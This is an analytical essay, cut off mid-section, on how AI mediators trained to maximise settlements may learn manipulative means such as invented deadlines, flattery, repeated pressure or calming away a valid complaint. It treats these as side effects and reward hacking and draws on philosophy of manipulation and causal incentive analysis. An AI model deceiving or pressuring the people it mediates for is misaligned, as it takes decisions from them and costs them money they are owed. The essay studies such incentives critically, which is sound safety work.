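# Manipulation as a Side Effect When AI Systems Pursue Socially Valued Goals

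## The question and its terms

Some AI systems are meant to achieve a *socially valued goal*, an outcome that most people would endorse for its own sake, such as a settled dispute or a statement that a divided group can sign. A system that works through conversation does this by changing what people believe, how they feel or which options they see, and some ways of doing this wrong or harm the people the system should be helping. Does that happen even when the developer wants only the good outcome? If so, how does it happen, and how could the developer find out before releasing the system?

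### A quarrel over a jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) base an experiment on a small dispute that illustrates most of the problem. A buyer orders a basketball jersey online for her sick nephew and believes the wrong one has arrived. The seller says she misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each posts a bad review of the other. They now have four issues to settle: the refund (none, partial or full), her review, his review, and who, if anyone, apologises. Suppose the sales platform adds an AI mediator and tells it to help them reach a settlement. The mediator is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. It reads the chat and can post a message after each turn.

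It could do so by pointing out a trade. Hale and Gratch expressed each side's priorities as 100 points spread over the four issues. Their simulated buyer put 57 points on getting a refund and only 14 on keeping her own review up. The people who played the seller put an average of 39 on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting that review removed. Hale and Gratch counted a partial refund as half of a full one. Compared with no refund and the review still up, a partial refund in exchange for taking down the review leaves the buyer 14.5 points better off and the average seller about 11 points better off. A mediator that points out this trade to them is using *rational persuasion*, which means influencing people with relevant facts and sound reasons that they can examine and reject.

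The mediator could also calm someone down. The buyer is furious. The mediator acknowledges her disappointment and restates her complaint without the insults, and a little later she accepts an offer she would have rejected at the start. This is *emotion regulation*, which means changing what emotions a person has or how strongly they feel them. People often regulate their own emotions, but here the mediator is regulating the buyer's.

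Suppose the listing was misleading, so her claim to a refund is sound. The mediator falsely tells her that the seller is about to withdraw his offer of store credit, or says that someone as reasonable as her would surely not fight over a jersey. She gives up the refund. This is *manipulation*, which we can provisionally define as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, although philosophers have rival accounts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) includes false urgency among the eight manipulative cues it looks for in a model's messages. Flattery is less clear-cut. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) lists it among the things that build trust and rapport, and trust can make a person as receptive to a good argument as to a trick.

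The goal in each case is a settlement, but the *means* differ. The means are what the system does to people's beliefs, feelings or options in order to reach its goal. The *objective*, which is easy to confuse with the goal, is what the developer writes down for the system to achieve, in training or in instructions. For a mediator, it might be the share of disputes that end in agreement. A *side effect* is an effect of the system's actions that the objective does not include. If the objective includes only agreements, the buyer's lost refund is a side effect.

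The code for human mediators, *mediators standards of conduct* (2026), bases mediation on *self-determination*, the principle that the parties themselves decide whether to settle and on what terms. It calls for a "voluntary, uncoerced decision" based on free and informed choices, and it forbids the mediator to impose a settlement. Some court programmes also forbid mediators to undermine self-determination to raise the settlement rate, which is the number a careless developer would reward. In the last version of the story, nobody forced the buyer, but her choice was not informed.

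### Broken vases and hurried buyers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and nobody can list everything in advance. When an objective covers only one aspect of a large environment, the system has no reason to spare the rest, and it may cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage on its task.

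Amodei and colleagues distinguished side effects from *reward hacking*, where the system gets the score without doing what the designer wanted. Their example is a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess. The hurried settlement could be either, depending on the goal. If the goal is only to end the dispute, the mediator has reached it, and the harm to the buyer is a side effect. If the goal is an *endorsed agreement*, one that the parties still accept once they have had time to reflect and know the relevant facts, then the mediator has got the score without reaching the goal, which is reward hacking. Most people who want disputes settled probably have something like an endorsed agreement in mind, but it is far easier to count agreements at signing than to count those the parties still accept a month later.

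The vase and the buyer also differ in whether the side effect contributes to the system's success. Breaking the vase does not help the robot deliver the box. If the vase were steel, the box would still arrive by the same path, so the breakage is an *incidental* side effect. The buyer, however, agreed to the settlement because her judgement was weakened. She would not have agreed if she had been given a day to think and the truth about the store credit.

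The term *instrumental side effect* suits her case, although it has no settled definition in the literature. In what follows it means a harm that comes with the very means by which a system reaches its goal, and that its objective does not count. (Whether the system also *intends* the harm is a separate question, for which formal definitions exist.)

One well-known definition of a side effect would exclude some of these cases. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. A robot that breaks a vase it could have gone round has caused a side effect, but a robot that breaks eggs to cook an omelette has not. In the jersey case, if a partial refund could have been traded for a review, false urgency was unnecessary and the harm to the buyer is a side effect. But if the seller would never have paid anything, no honest message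 could have produced an agreement. The harm is then necessary for the objective, so the definition excludes it just where the temptation to manipulate is greatest. Krakovna's definition works well for its own purpose, which is to stop robots from doing needless damage, but for a mediator it would leave out the worst cases.

Penalising broken vases makes the robot take a slightly longer path, whereas penalising false urgency means giving up every settlement that depended on it. Giving up those settlements may be right, but the product will score worse on the developer's own measure of success.

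Measuring how much the mediator changes people would not reveal the problem either. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna doubted that any useful measure of impact could leave out what humans care about. The example discussed was a bucket of water knocked into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special. Similarly, a large drop in the buyer's anger may be a relief or a loss to her, and we cannot tell which from the size of the drop.

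### Harm in the attempt and harm in the result

Suppose that the mediator invents the deadline and the buyer does not believe it. She asks the seller, learns that the store credit is still on offer, and goes on arguing for her refund. She has lost nothing, but the mediator still tried to get a decision from her by impairing her judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues call this a *process harm*, a wrong done by the manipulative attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds. A successful attempt can also leave the person's other interests intact. The false deadline might hurry her into accepting the partial refund, which she prefers to no refund at all. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) note in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that people can end up materially better off and still lose autonomy.

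*Outcome harm* is the damage that follows when a person's changed belief or action works against their interests, and it can occur without manipulation. For example, an honest mediator shows the buyer that her best course is to return the jersey for a full refund. She posts it, but the seller's business fails before he pays, which nobody had reason to expect. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person persuaded, with good reasons, to feed a child a nutritious meal that happens to contain something the child is allergic to.

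Akbulut and colleagues use "outcome harm" only for cases where manipulation has succeeded and damaged the person's interests, while El-Sayed and colleagues allow that rational persuasion can also lead to it. The wider usage is better for judging mediators, because the narrow one would not count an honest mediator's bad settlements and would make honesty look safer than it is. A check for one kind of harm can miss the other. Someone reading the chat could spot the invented deadline but would not know that the seller was going bankrupt. A survey of the parties six months later would reveal the unpaid refund but would probably count the buyer who was hurried into a decent deal as satisfied.

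### Why a good goal is no protection

A system with a harmless goal can still learn to manipulate people, because its objective scores the result. An agreement counts as an agreement whether it came from a trade, a calmer buyer or an invented deadline. Suppose, hypothetically, that honest suggestions settle 60 disputes in 100 and that adding some false urgency raises this to 70. Training that rewards agreements will then favour false urgency, even though agreements are good. The more weight the developer gives to agreements, the stronger this pressure becomes.

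*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) discusses *instrumental goals*, which a system pursues only because they help it achieve something else. Bengio and colleagues argue that the original goal need not be harmful, because a system pursuing a goal that humans gave it may choose a plan with a subgoal they would disapprove of. They are concerned with catastrophes, but their reasoning also applies to something as small as a refund. For a system that needs the buyer's signature, getting her to stop thinking about the listing is a useful subgoal. Gabriel and colleagues likewise trace some manipulation to a badly specified objective, with no bad intent on the developer's part. In their example, a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement plays on users' worries about their bodies and doesn't mention the risks of too much exercise. Maximising engagement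 is easy to criticise, but the mediator is a harder case because hardly anyone objects to its purpose.

The argument shows only a possibility. Dishonest means raise the score only where they work better than the available honest ones, and the system has to find them. Whether these two conditions hold is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one kind of dispute to another.

A developer could improve the objective by scoring the quality of an agreement as well as whether the parties reach one. Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators this way, with a bonus only when the parties agreed and a larger one the more of the possible joint benefit the agreement captured. Such a score is lower when the buyer is denied her refund, because she loses 57 points and the average seller gains only 39. But the score doesn't depend on how the parties came to accept the terms, so a mediator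 that lied to get the best available trade would collect the full bonus. Their AI mediator's written instructions were to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, which does cover how the agreement is reached. Only testing can show whether a model keeps to such instructions when pressure would settle more disputes.

### What the mediator is for

There are equally good reasons for a mediator to calm people. People go to mediators partly for that. Anger tends to provoke anger, and Hale and Gratch cite earlier research in which negotiators who felt worse about each other earned less in total. In one exchange in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025), a buyer asks for a refund and offers to return the item. The seller then accuses the buyer of lying, threatens to report fraud and walks away.

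Hale and Gratch print a sadder dispute, in which the simulated buyer and the person playing the seller had both accepted a full refund in exchange for the jersey's return. With a human mediator in the chat, they went on to quarrel about the reviews and an apology until the seller refused to deal with such a customer and the buyer walked away. About one in five disputes in the collection that includes the jersey story ends without agreement. An unsettled dispute also does harm, because the buyer has no money back, the seller keeps a bad review, and the two are still in conflict. A developer who counts only the harms of intervening leaves these out.

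El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good deliberation takes relevant emotions into account. A person in a rage may be unable to weigh an offer, so a mediator who calms her can help her regain her judgement. People also pay to be persuaded, for instance by weight-loss programmes. Even influence that bypasses reasoning can seem harmless. Gabriel and colleagues mention German motorways where painted lines grow closer together before a dangerous stretch, so that drivers feel they are speeding up and slow down without thinking about it.

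However, a buyer's anger is sometimes a sign that she has been wronged. If the seller did cheat her, her anger may be the only thing that stops her from signing away her refund, and a mediator that soothes her removes her resistance without answering her complaint. The same soothing words can therefore help one buyer and harm another, depending on whether her claim is sound, what she agreed to when she accepted the mediator, and whether she would still accept the deal the next day. This makes calming a much harder case to judge than lying about a deadline.

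Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. Philosophers have argued about when influence for a good end wrongs a person, and formal analysis can show when a reward for agreement also rewards changing people's feelings. Human mediation and reconciliation programmes have a longer record than any AI system. In experiments with human participants, AI systems have mediated disputes, drafted groups' shared statements, and argued for widely accepted causes. Other studies train or simulate models with no human participants, and developers test systems before release. The last two kinds of work need a distinction between *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative means, and *efficacy*, how far its influence changes what people believe or do. For example, an AI mediator that invents deadlines in every chat but never changes what anyone believes or does has a high propensity and no efficacy.

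## Philosophical argument: when influence for a good end is wrong

Hardly anyone would defend a mediator that invents a deadline, but it is harder to say exactly why doing so is wrong. The reason matters because it also affects whether the mediator may calm the buyer down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, distinguishes two questions: what makes an influence manipulative, and when and why manipulation is wrong. Philosophers disagree about both, and until recently few studied everyday manipulation for its own sake.

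### Four accounts of manipulation

On the simplest account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the purest case if it worked as well as people imagine. Read literally, though, this definition doesn't count the invented deadline as manipulation, because the buyer reasons correctly from the false premise the mediator gave her. She hears that the store credit is about to disappear, decides that some credit is better than nothing, and accepts.

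Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation instead would include far too much. Graphic warnings about smoking can move people without telling them anything new, and a candidate who dresses up for an interview gives the panel little evidence about himself. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that we often take a credible person's word without deliberating about it. Under this definition, calming the buyer in any way would be manipulation, even plainly acknowledging that she is disappointed.

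Several philosophers therefore identify manipulation by the damage it does to a person's reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short. On this view, the invented deadline is manipulation and the trade is not. Whether calming the buyer is manipulation depends on how it affects her thinking. It remains unclear which reasons matter. The buyer may have a financial reason to take a partial refund and a moral reason to hold a dishonest seller to account, and once calm she may follow the first and lose sight of the second.

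A rival account makes secrecy the essential feature. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by asking herself what was moving her. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation. The invented deadline is therefore manipulation, and the openly stated trade is not. Calming the buyer could be manipulation if she does not realise that the sympathy is meant to get her to sign.

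Klenk objects that people can recognize manipulation and still be subject to it. For example, an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and the visitors know why. A website makes cancelling a subscription so tiresome that customers give up, even though they can see the obstacle. Susser and colleagues suspect that overt temptation is usually covert influence that has failed, because once we know about an influence we can allow for it in our decision. This is a reasonable answer about the cookies but a poor one about the subscription, because knowing about the obstacle doesn't remove it.

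Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. The invented deadline gives the buyer a false belief. Telling her that someone so reasonable would not fight over a jersey turns her attention from the listing to her self-image. We cannot judge whether calming her was manipulative until we know whether her anger suited the situation.

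Noggle's original version does not easily cover nagging. A mediator that can post after every turn could ask the buyer fifteen times to reconsider, without saying anything false, until she gives in. Noggle later revised the account to cover such pressure, arguing that someone who gives in against her better judgement is also making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

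Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective and whose method is not explained by an aim of revealing reasons to the person. He called this carelessness in the title of *(Online) manipulation* but now calls it indifference, because manipulators often plan with great care. A mediator that invents a deadline is plainly indifferent, but one that points out the trade may be too. If its training rewarded only settlements, it proposes trades because they settle disputes, and the buyer is lucky that the effective message was also informative.

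Klenk recognizes the risk that every generative AI system would count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for telling good systems from bad ones. He suggests working out what the system would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and treating a difference from the actual output as a sign of indifference. An honest adviser would also have mentioned the trade but not the deadline, so only the mention of the deadline is a sign of indifference.

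### When calming repairs judgement and when it damages it

Suppose the listing named the player clearly and the buyer misread it. The seller offers a partial refund if she takes down her review. By her own priorities, this leaves her 14.5 points better off than getting no refund and leaving the review up, and she can't get a better deal. But the seller has publicly called her a liar, and she is about to refuse out of spite. The mediator writes that it must be upsetting to buy a present and end up insulted, and asks what she most wants from the conversation. She cools down, realises she wants money towards another jersey, and accepts. The next day she is glad she did.

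Now suppose the photograph in the listing shows the jersey she meant to buy, but the seller sent a different one. If she filed a claim with the platform and attached the photograph, she would get a full refund and could leave her review up. The seller makes the same offer and the mediator sends the same message. She cools down, stops going back to the photograph, and accepts. By accepting, she gives up 42.5 points on the same scale.

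By Noggle's standards, her anger in the first case was out of proportion and fixed her attention on the insult, so calming her improved her judgement. In the second case, her anger suited the situation and kept her attention on the photograph, the most relevant fact in the dispute. If relevant emotions belong in good reasoning, as El-Sayed and colleagues hold, a person who loses a justified emotion can also lose information.

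Justified anger can also hinder the person who feels it. The buyer with the photograph might be so furious that she spends her evening composing insults and misses the deadline for filing a claim. Being calmer would help her, as long as she didn't lose sight of her complaint. A mediator could calm her by restating the complaint without the insults, saying that she ordered the jersey in the photograph and received a different one. It could instead tell her that mix-ups happen and that it is time to look forward. Both messages might calm her equally, but only the first leaves her with the argument for her refund.

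This suggests checking whether the buyer, after the mediator has calmed her, can still say what she thinks the seller did wrong and what she could claim for it. The check works even when the mediator does not know who is right, which is usually the case. A buyer who misread the listing loses nothing by having her complaint restated accurately, and she may notice her error when she sees the complaint written down.

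Some defenders of Noggle's approach hold that an influence is manipulative if the influencer regards the resulting state of mind as faulty, while others hold that the state must actually be faulty. A human mediator who calms the buyer because he sincerely but wrongly thinks she is overreacting manipulates her only on the second view. That view is much easier to apply to a language model, because its beliefs are in dispute.

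The accounts give these verdicts on the mediator's moves, assuming that someone intends the effect where an account requires it:

| The mediator's move | Damage to reasoning | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the trade | No | No | No | Only if an adviser who aimed to inform her would have written something else |
| Calms unjustified anger | No | Unclear: possibly hidden, but it corrects a weakness | No | Depends on why it chose the message |
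| Calms justified anger so that she drops her complaint | Yes | Yes, if she does not notice | Yes | Depends on why it chose the message |
| Invents a deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Applying each of these accounts to a real mediator requires different evidence. Noggle's requires the facts about the listing, the hidden-influence account requires knowledge of what the buyer noticed, and Klenk's requires an explanation of why the system produced one message rather than another. A chat transcript may contain none of this. Klenk doubts that anyone can recognise manipulation from wording alone, since "you promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

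### Whether the result can justify the method

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would weigh the benefits of false urgency against its harms. In the hypothetical figures used earlier, it settles ten more disputes in every hundred. This rids some sellers of an unfair review, but some of the ten buyers lose a refund they deserved. People who learn that a platform's mediator invents deadlines will also stop believing real ones, and the platform will then lose some honest settlements. The benefits may or may not outweigh these harms, so consequentialism gives no blanket permission to deceive people for their own good.

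Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. One common response is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. A more permissive view is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, and that the presumption disappears in some settings, such as football, where a player who tricks an opponent with a feint has nothing to regret.

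Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. His examples include using non-rational influence to ease someone's insecurities so that a conversation can continue. Calming an angry buyer during mediation seems similar, but mediation can end with the buyer signing away her money, whereas a pleasant conversation commits nobody to anything. Cohen's cases therefore support calming people to keep them talking more than they support calming them to get a signature.

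The bomb case also gives little support for the mediator's lying. The terrorist is about to commit a terrible wrong, many lives depend on the answer, and the interrogator has run out of honest methods, whereas the buyer has done nothing wrong, the stakes are modest, and an honest trade is often available. On the *pro tanto* view, even the interrogator should avoid manipulation if he can get the answer without it. If the seller will never pay anything, the mediator may have no honest way to reach a settlement. But the only settlement left is then one in which the buyer gives way, so much of the benefit goes to the seller. Deception would be harder to judge if it could briefly be used to stop two armed groups from fighting, but an argument for it in that case would not carry over to refunds.

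A defender of the mediator might reply that the buyer herself is better off, since half a refund is better than months of quarrelling. This justification is *paternalistic*, meaning it appeals to a person's own good as a reason for interfering with her choice. Much of the recent debate about paternalism concerns *nudges*, which steer people by changing how options are presented without forcing anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showing that a nudge benefits people does not settle whether it wrongfully manipulates them. This implies that harm to the target is not the only thing that can make manipulation wrong.

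Defenders of nudging argue that some steering is unavoidable. The mediator has to mention either the partial refund or the apology first, and whichever comes first may get more attention. The entry responds that a passenger in a crowded subway car is bound to bump into people, but this does not entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for his interview. Similarly, the mediator must put the options in some order, but its developer does not have to train it to choose whichever order makes the buyer concede.

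Susser and colleagues argue that nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they help people stop and think. They consider it plausibly manipulative to put healthy food at eye level, because this works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias, although the benefit may still justify it. The mediator's equivalent of a nutrition label would be a short table of the possible terms and what each party would gain or lose. A developer would have to show that this table was not enough before it could justify anything more covert.

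Paternalism also suits mediation poorly because a mediator has two people to look after. What is good for the buyer may be bad for the seller, and the platform has its own interest in fewer open disputes. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) lists serving outside interests as a separate reason why influence may be unethical. A platform that says it is hurrying the buyer for her own good should at least be able to show that it would do so even if her complaint cost it nothing.

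### Respect for the person's own decision

Critics of paternalism usually appeal to autonomy. On this view, the buyer should decide whether the half refund is worth taking, even if she decides badly. The mediators' principle of self-determination rests on much the same idea. But manipulation can also help a person keep to her own decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back.

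Mediation has milder versions of this. At the start of the chat, the buyer might write that she would be content with half her money and does not want to lose her temper again. An hour later, the seller provokes her and she wants to call everything off. Flattering her into returning to her plan arguably serves her autonomy, but the mediator could instead remind her of what she wrote and ask whether it still holds. The same is true of the woman and her friend. Even if the manipulation is justified overall, an honest method would have been better.

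SHAPE stands for secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (the authors' word for influence that serves interests other than those of the person influenced). Its authors do not try to define manipulation. They start from the view that influence is acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrongful, and under agency they describe five such properties, which may overlap:

- **Removing options.** The mediator never mentions that the buyer can file a claim with the platform.
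- **Conditional costs or offers.** It hints that refusing a settlement will count against her account.
- **Lack of consent.** The platform adds the mediator to a private chat without asking.
- **Bypassing reason.** It repeats the seller's version of events until it sounds true, as often-repeated statements tend to.
- **Irresistibility.** It flatters her so skilfully that she finds it hard to refuse.

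The first of these properties applies to what the mediator left out in the case of the misleading photograph. Even with the soothing message, the buyer would probably have kept her refund if the mediator had also told her about the claim procedure. A search for manipulative phrases would miss that omission. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues do not treat the properties as proof of wrongdoing. Salaries are conditional offers, people give up some agency when they follow a recipe to get a better dinner, and a mediator may leave out an option because it is irrelevant. A developer can use the list to identify which features need an explanation.

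### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The *doctrine of double effect* holds that causing harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of doing good is sometimes permissible, even where causing the same harm as a means to that good would not be. The usual illustration compares a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some people living nearby will die, with one who bombs the neighbourhood to break the enemy's will. Traditional versions also require the good to be important enough to justify the side effect.

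Researchers in machine ethics have written this doctrine into software. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) list three frameworks that apply it, one of which also applies a stricter rule, "do no harm". A related rule, "do no instrumental harm", keeps only the doctrine's restriction on means. Under this rule, a plan may cause harm as a side effect but never as a way of reaching its goal.

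This rule permits the robot with the box to break the vase, because breaking it does not help the delivery. On its own, the rule therefore permits incidental side effects, however large. It was designed for cases like the hurried buyer's, in which the mediator got its settlement by impairing her judgement.

Whether the rule permits what the mediator did depends on what counts as harm. If only material losses count, the rule permits it. The mediator needed the buyer to believe in the deadline, but it would have counted the settlement equally if she had come out ahead, so her lost money was a side effect. If impairing someone's judgement is itself a harm, as it is on El-Sayed and colleagues' notion of process harm, the rule forbids it, because the impairment was the means of reaching the settlement. The choice of definition matters most when a false deadline hurries the buyer into a deal that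 suits her. She has lost no money, so a developer who counts only material losses will find no violation.

The same distinction applies to calming the buyer. If she has misread the listing, the mediator achieves the settlement by restoring her judgement, which harms nobody. But if the photograph proves her right, the mediator achieves it by getting her to drop a valid complaint. Honest persuasion may also hurt, since she may be embarrassed when the mediator shows her that she misread the listing. The rule allows this because the listing changes her mind and the embarrassment is a side effect.

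Kant's principle that nobody should treat another person merely as a means might let us do without a definition of harm. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe a way to program something like it, by forbidding any action that affects a person when affecting her is not the action's aim. They also warn that the principle, taken literally, rules out any action that affects someone without her consent. A mediator that points out a good trade in order to settle a dispute would break the programmed rule, because it changes the buyer's mind for the sake of the settlement. We therefore need to know what the buyer agreed to.

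### What agreeing to mediation covers

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. As Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues observe, it plausibly distinguishes strenuous exercise from forced labour. Someone who accepts a mediator can expect it to suggest terms, reword hostile messages and try to keep the conversation calm. She has not agreed to be given false information about the other side's offer, and would hardly expect it. She accepted the mediator on the understanding that the decision would remain hers, and false information takes much of that decision away from her.

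Calming that makes her forget her complaint lies somewhere in between. A general agreement to mediation probably does not cover it, since few people would expect keeping the peace to include this. The agreement also has to be informed, and there has to be another way to pursue the dispute. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that lay users may not understand an AI system and may have no comparable alternative to it. If the platform will consider a refund only after a session with its mediator, a ticked box is weak evidence that the buyer wanted the session.

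Klenk leaves open whether someone can agree to be manipulated, and mentions people who might willingly use a health assistant that relies on manipulative tactics. Similarly, a buyer who knows her own temper might ask the mediator to calm her down by whatever works. The mediator doesn't seem to wrong her by doing so, as long as she knows roughly what she is asking for and can change her mind. But she is most likely to change her mind when she is angry, and she has told the mediator to treat her anger as the problem. A careful design would let her end the arrangement at any time without having to calm down first.

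Developers often propose disclosure as a remedy, but a platform could disclose several different things. It could tell the buyer that the mediator is an AI, that its developer trained it to increase settlements, or that a particular message is meant to lower her anger. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues distinguish secrecy about intent from secrecy about means. A user may know that a recommender system is meant to keep her watching but not how it does so. Likewise, telling the buyer that the mediator was trained to increase settlements doesn't help her judge whether the deadline is real.

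On Klenk's view, full disclosure need not end manipulation, because the visitors know about the cookies and still feel the pull. If manipulation were hidden influence, disclosure would end it. He adds that defining manipulation as hidden puts the burden on victims to learn to detect it, when regulating the people responsible may be the better remedy.

Disclosure is perhaps more useful as a thought experiment, in which the developer asks whether a message would still work if the buyer knew exactly how it was meant to work. The trade would, because she can check the terms, and an accurate restatement of her complaint would probably still help. The invented deadline would fail because disclosing it means admitting that it is false. The thought experiment misses pressure, however, because a buyer can know that the mediator is wearing her down with fifteen requests and still be worn down.

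Another difficulty is that each party can consent only for themselves. The seller may be delighted for the mediator to soothe the buyer, but the anger is hers, so he cannot consent on her behalf. Nor can she authorise the mediator to influence him. They could both accept a common rule, for instance that the mediator may calm whoever is angry, but the rule could still affect them unequally. If the seller sent the wrong jersey, he may well be the calmer of the two, and calming both parties would mainly weaken the one with the grievance. Anyone who agrees to such a rule should know that it may have this effect.

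An agreement that both parties still endorse a year later may be bad for people outside the dispute, who never agreed to it. In exchange for the partial refund, the buyer takes down a review that may be true, and the next customer buys from the same seller without the warning. This can happen even when the trade is honest, and an honest trade is not wrong in itself under any account of manipulation.

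### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Most of these accounts require some intention. Susser and colleagues and Renzo all hold that the manipulator acts intentionally. Noggle's account, which Werner (2024) calls influencer-centered in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, depends on what the influencer intends. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that the standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, but that nobody can identify one in many cases where algorithms select what people see.

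The same gap can arise with the AI mediator. Suppose its developer wanted settlements and never thought of false deadlines, and training favoured whatever text led to agreement. If the model has no intentions either, then on these accounts nobody has manipulated the buyer, although the same message from a human mediator would plainly be manipulation. This is strange because the buyer's position is the same in both cases.

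An account of manipulation that doesn't require intention may count too much influence as manipulation. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, someone's influence gives a man called Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The influence bypassed his reasoning, but the person did not manipulate him. An account without intentions has to explain how the mediator differs from that person.

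Klenk offers an explanation in terms of function. He describes website software that tests several designs and automatically keeps the one with the most sales, even if that design includes a trick the site's owner never noticed. The trick stays because it worked, though nobody intended it. Training can retain an invented deadline in the same way, whereas the influence on Daniel was not selected for its effect. This seems the best answer available, and it suits the question of side effects particularly well. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also focuses on manipulative behaviour without explicit human intent, because AI systems develop capabilities their designers may not foresee or intend.

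The functional account does require evidence about training. One invented deadline in a single chat might be a chance error, which would be a false statement but not yet manipulation. If deadlines become more frequent as training for settlements continues, and appear mostly when buyers hesitate, chance is a poor explanation. (Others define intention itself in causal terms that could apply to a program.)

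A system can be manipulative without being blameworthy. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues report that most machine ethicists and policymakers place moral responsibility on the people who design or deploy a system. A developer that did not intend the false deadlines may still be negligent, especially if it rewarded the mediator for settlements without checking how it obtained them. A developer that has seen the transcripts and left the mediator running can no longer claim it did not know about the deadlines.

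Calming the buyer also raises a problem because no agent is behind the mediator's words. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that generative AI systems invite people to experience their output as if an agent had produced it, whether or not they believe one did. When the mediator writes that it understands the buyer's disappointment, she may feel that somebody has understood her. If that feeling moves her to sign, even a gentle, well-meant message relies on something that may not be true. The mediator could avoid the problem by discussing only her complaint and making no claims about its own feelings.

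Philosophical argument can settle which influences need a justification and who must give it. A developer that allows false deadlines owes the buyer a justification that it is very unlikely to find in an ordinary consumer dispute. A developer that allows calming has to show that it does not make people drop their complaints, while one that allows the honest trade has to defend it mainly to future customers. Philosophical argument cannot settle how often a mediator does any of these things, or how many disputes would go unsettled without them.

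## Formal analysis: why a reward for agreement can reward changing people's feelings

A mediator rewarded for agreements can also earn that reward by making people less angry. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) trace incentives like this to the goal and the environment together. The incentive exists if calm buyers sign more often and the mediator's messages can calm them, even if nobody at the platform wants the buyer calm. A developer can use a formal model to check whether an objective creates such an incentive and whether a proposed fix would remove it.

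### A diagram of the dispute

A *causal influence diagram* shows a decision problem as labelled points joined by arrows. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) distinguish the decision the system makes, the utility it tries to maximise, and all other variables. An arrow between two variables means that the first directly affects the second, except that an arrow into the decision means the system can observe that variable before it acts. The arrows never form a loop, and none starts at the utility.

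In the jersey dispute, the decision is the mediator's message and the utility is a reward of 1 for each agreement. The simplest diagram is a single chain:

message → buyer's anger → agreement → reward

Two other chains lead from the message to agreement and so to the reward. One runs through the buyer's understanding of the terms, which is how pointing out a trade works. The other runs through haste, her sense that she has to decide now. The diagram also needs a variable for regret, which is whether she wishes a month later that she had not signed. Anger, haste and agreement all have arrows into regret, since a buyer who signs in a hurry with her complaint forgotten is more likely to regret it. No arrow leaves regret, because the developer doesn't measure it.

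The following numbers are invented. If the mediator stays silent, 45 disputes in 100 end in agreement. A policy is a rule for choosing messages. Under policy T, the mediator proposes trades, the agreement rate is 50%, and buyers later regret 5% of the agreements. Under policy S, the mediator soothes and hurries buyers, the agreement rate is 65%, and buyers later regret 30% of the agreements. Suppose that the 20 agreements S adds per 100 disputes, compared with silence, all come from changes in buyers' anger and haste, with 12 from calming buyers and 8 from hurrying them. Suppose also that such effects add up.

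A developer who rewards agreements will prefer S, since 65 is more than 50. To determine whether the mediator gains its reward *by way of* the buyer's anger or her anger merely happens to fall, we can use Everitt and colleagues' concept of an *instrumental control incentive*. There is such an incentive on a variable X when, for every optimal policy, the expected reward would change if X took the value it would have had after some other decision d, with all the policy's other effects left in place. In symbols, the condition is E[U with X as under d] ≠ E[U], where U is the utility and both expectations are conditional on what the system has observed.

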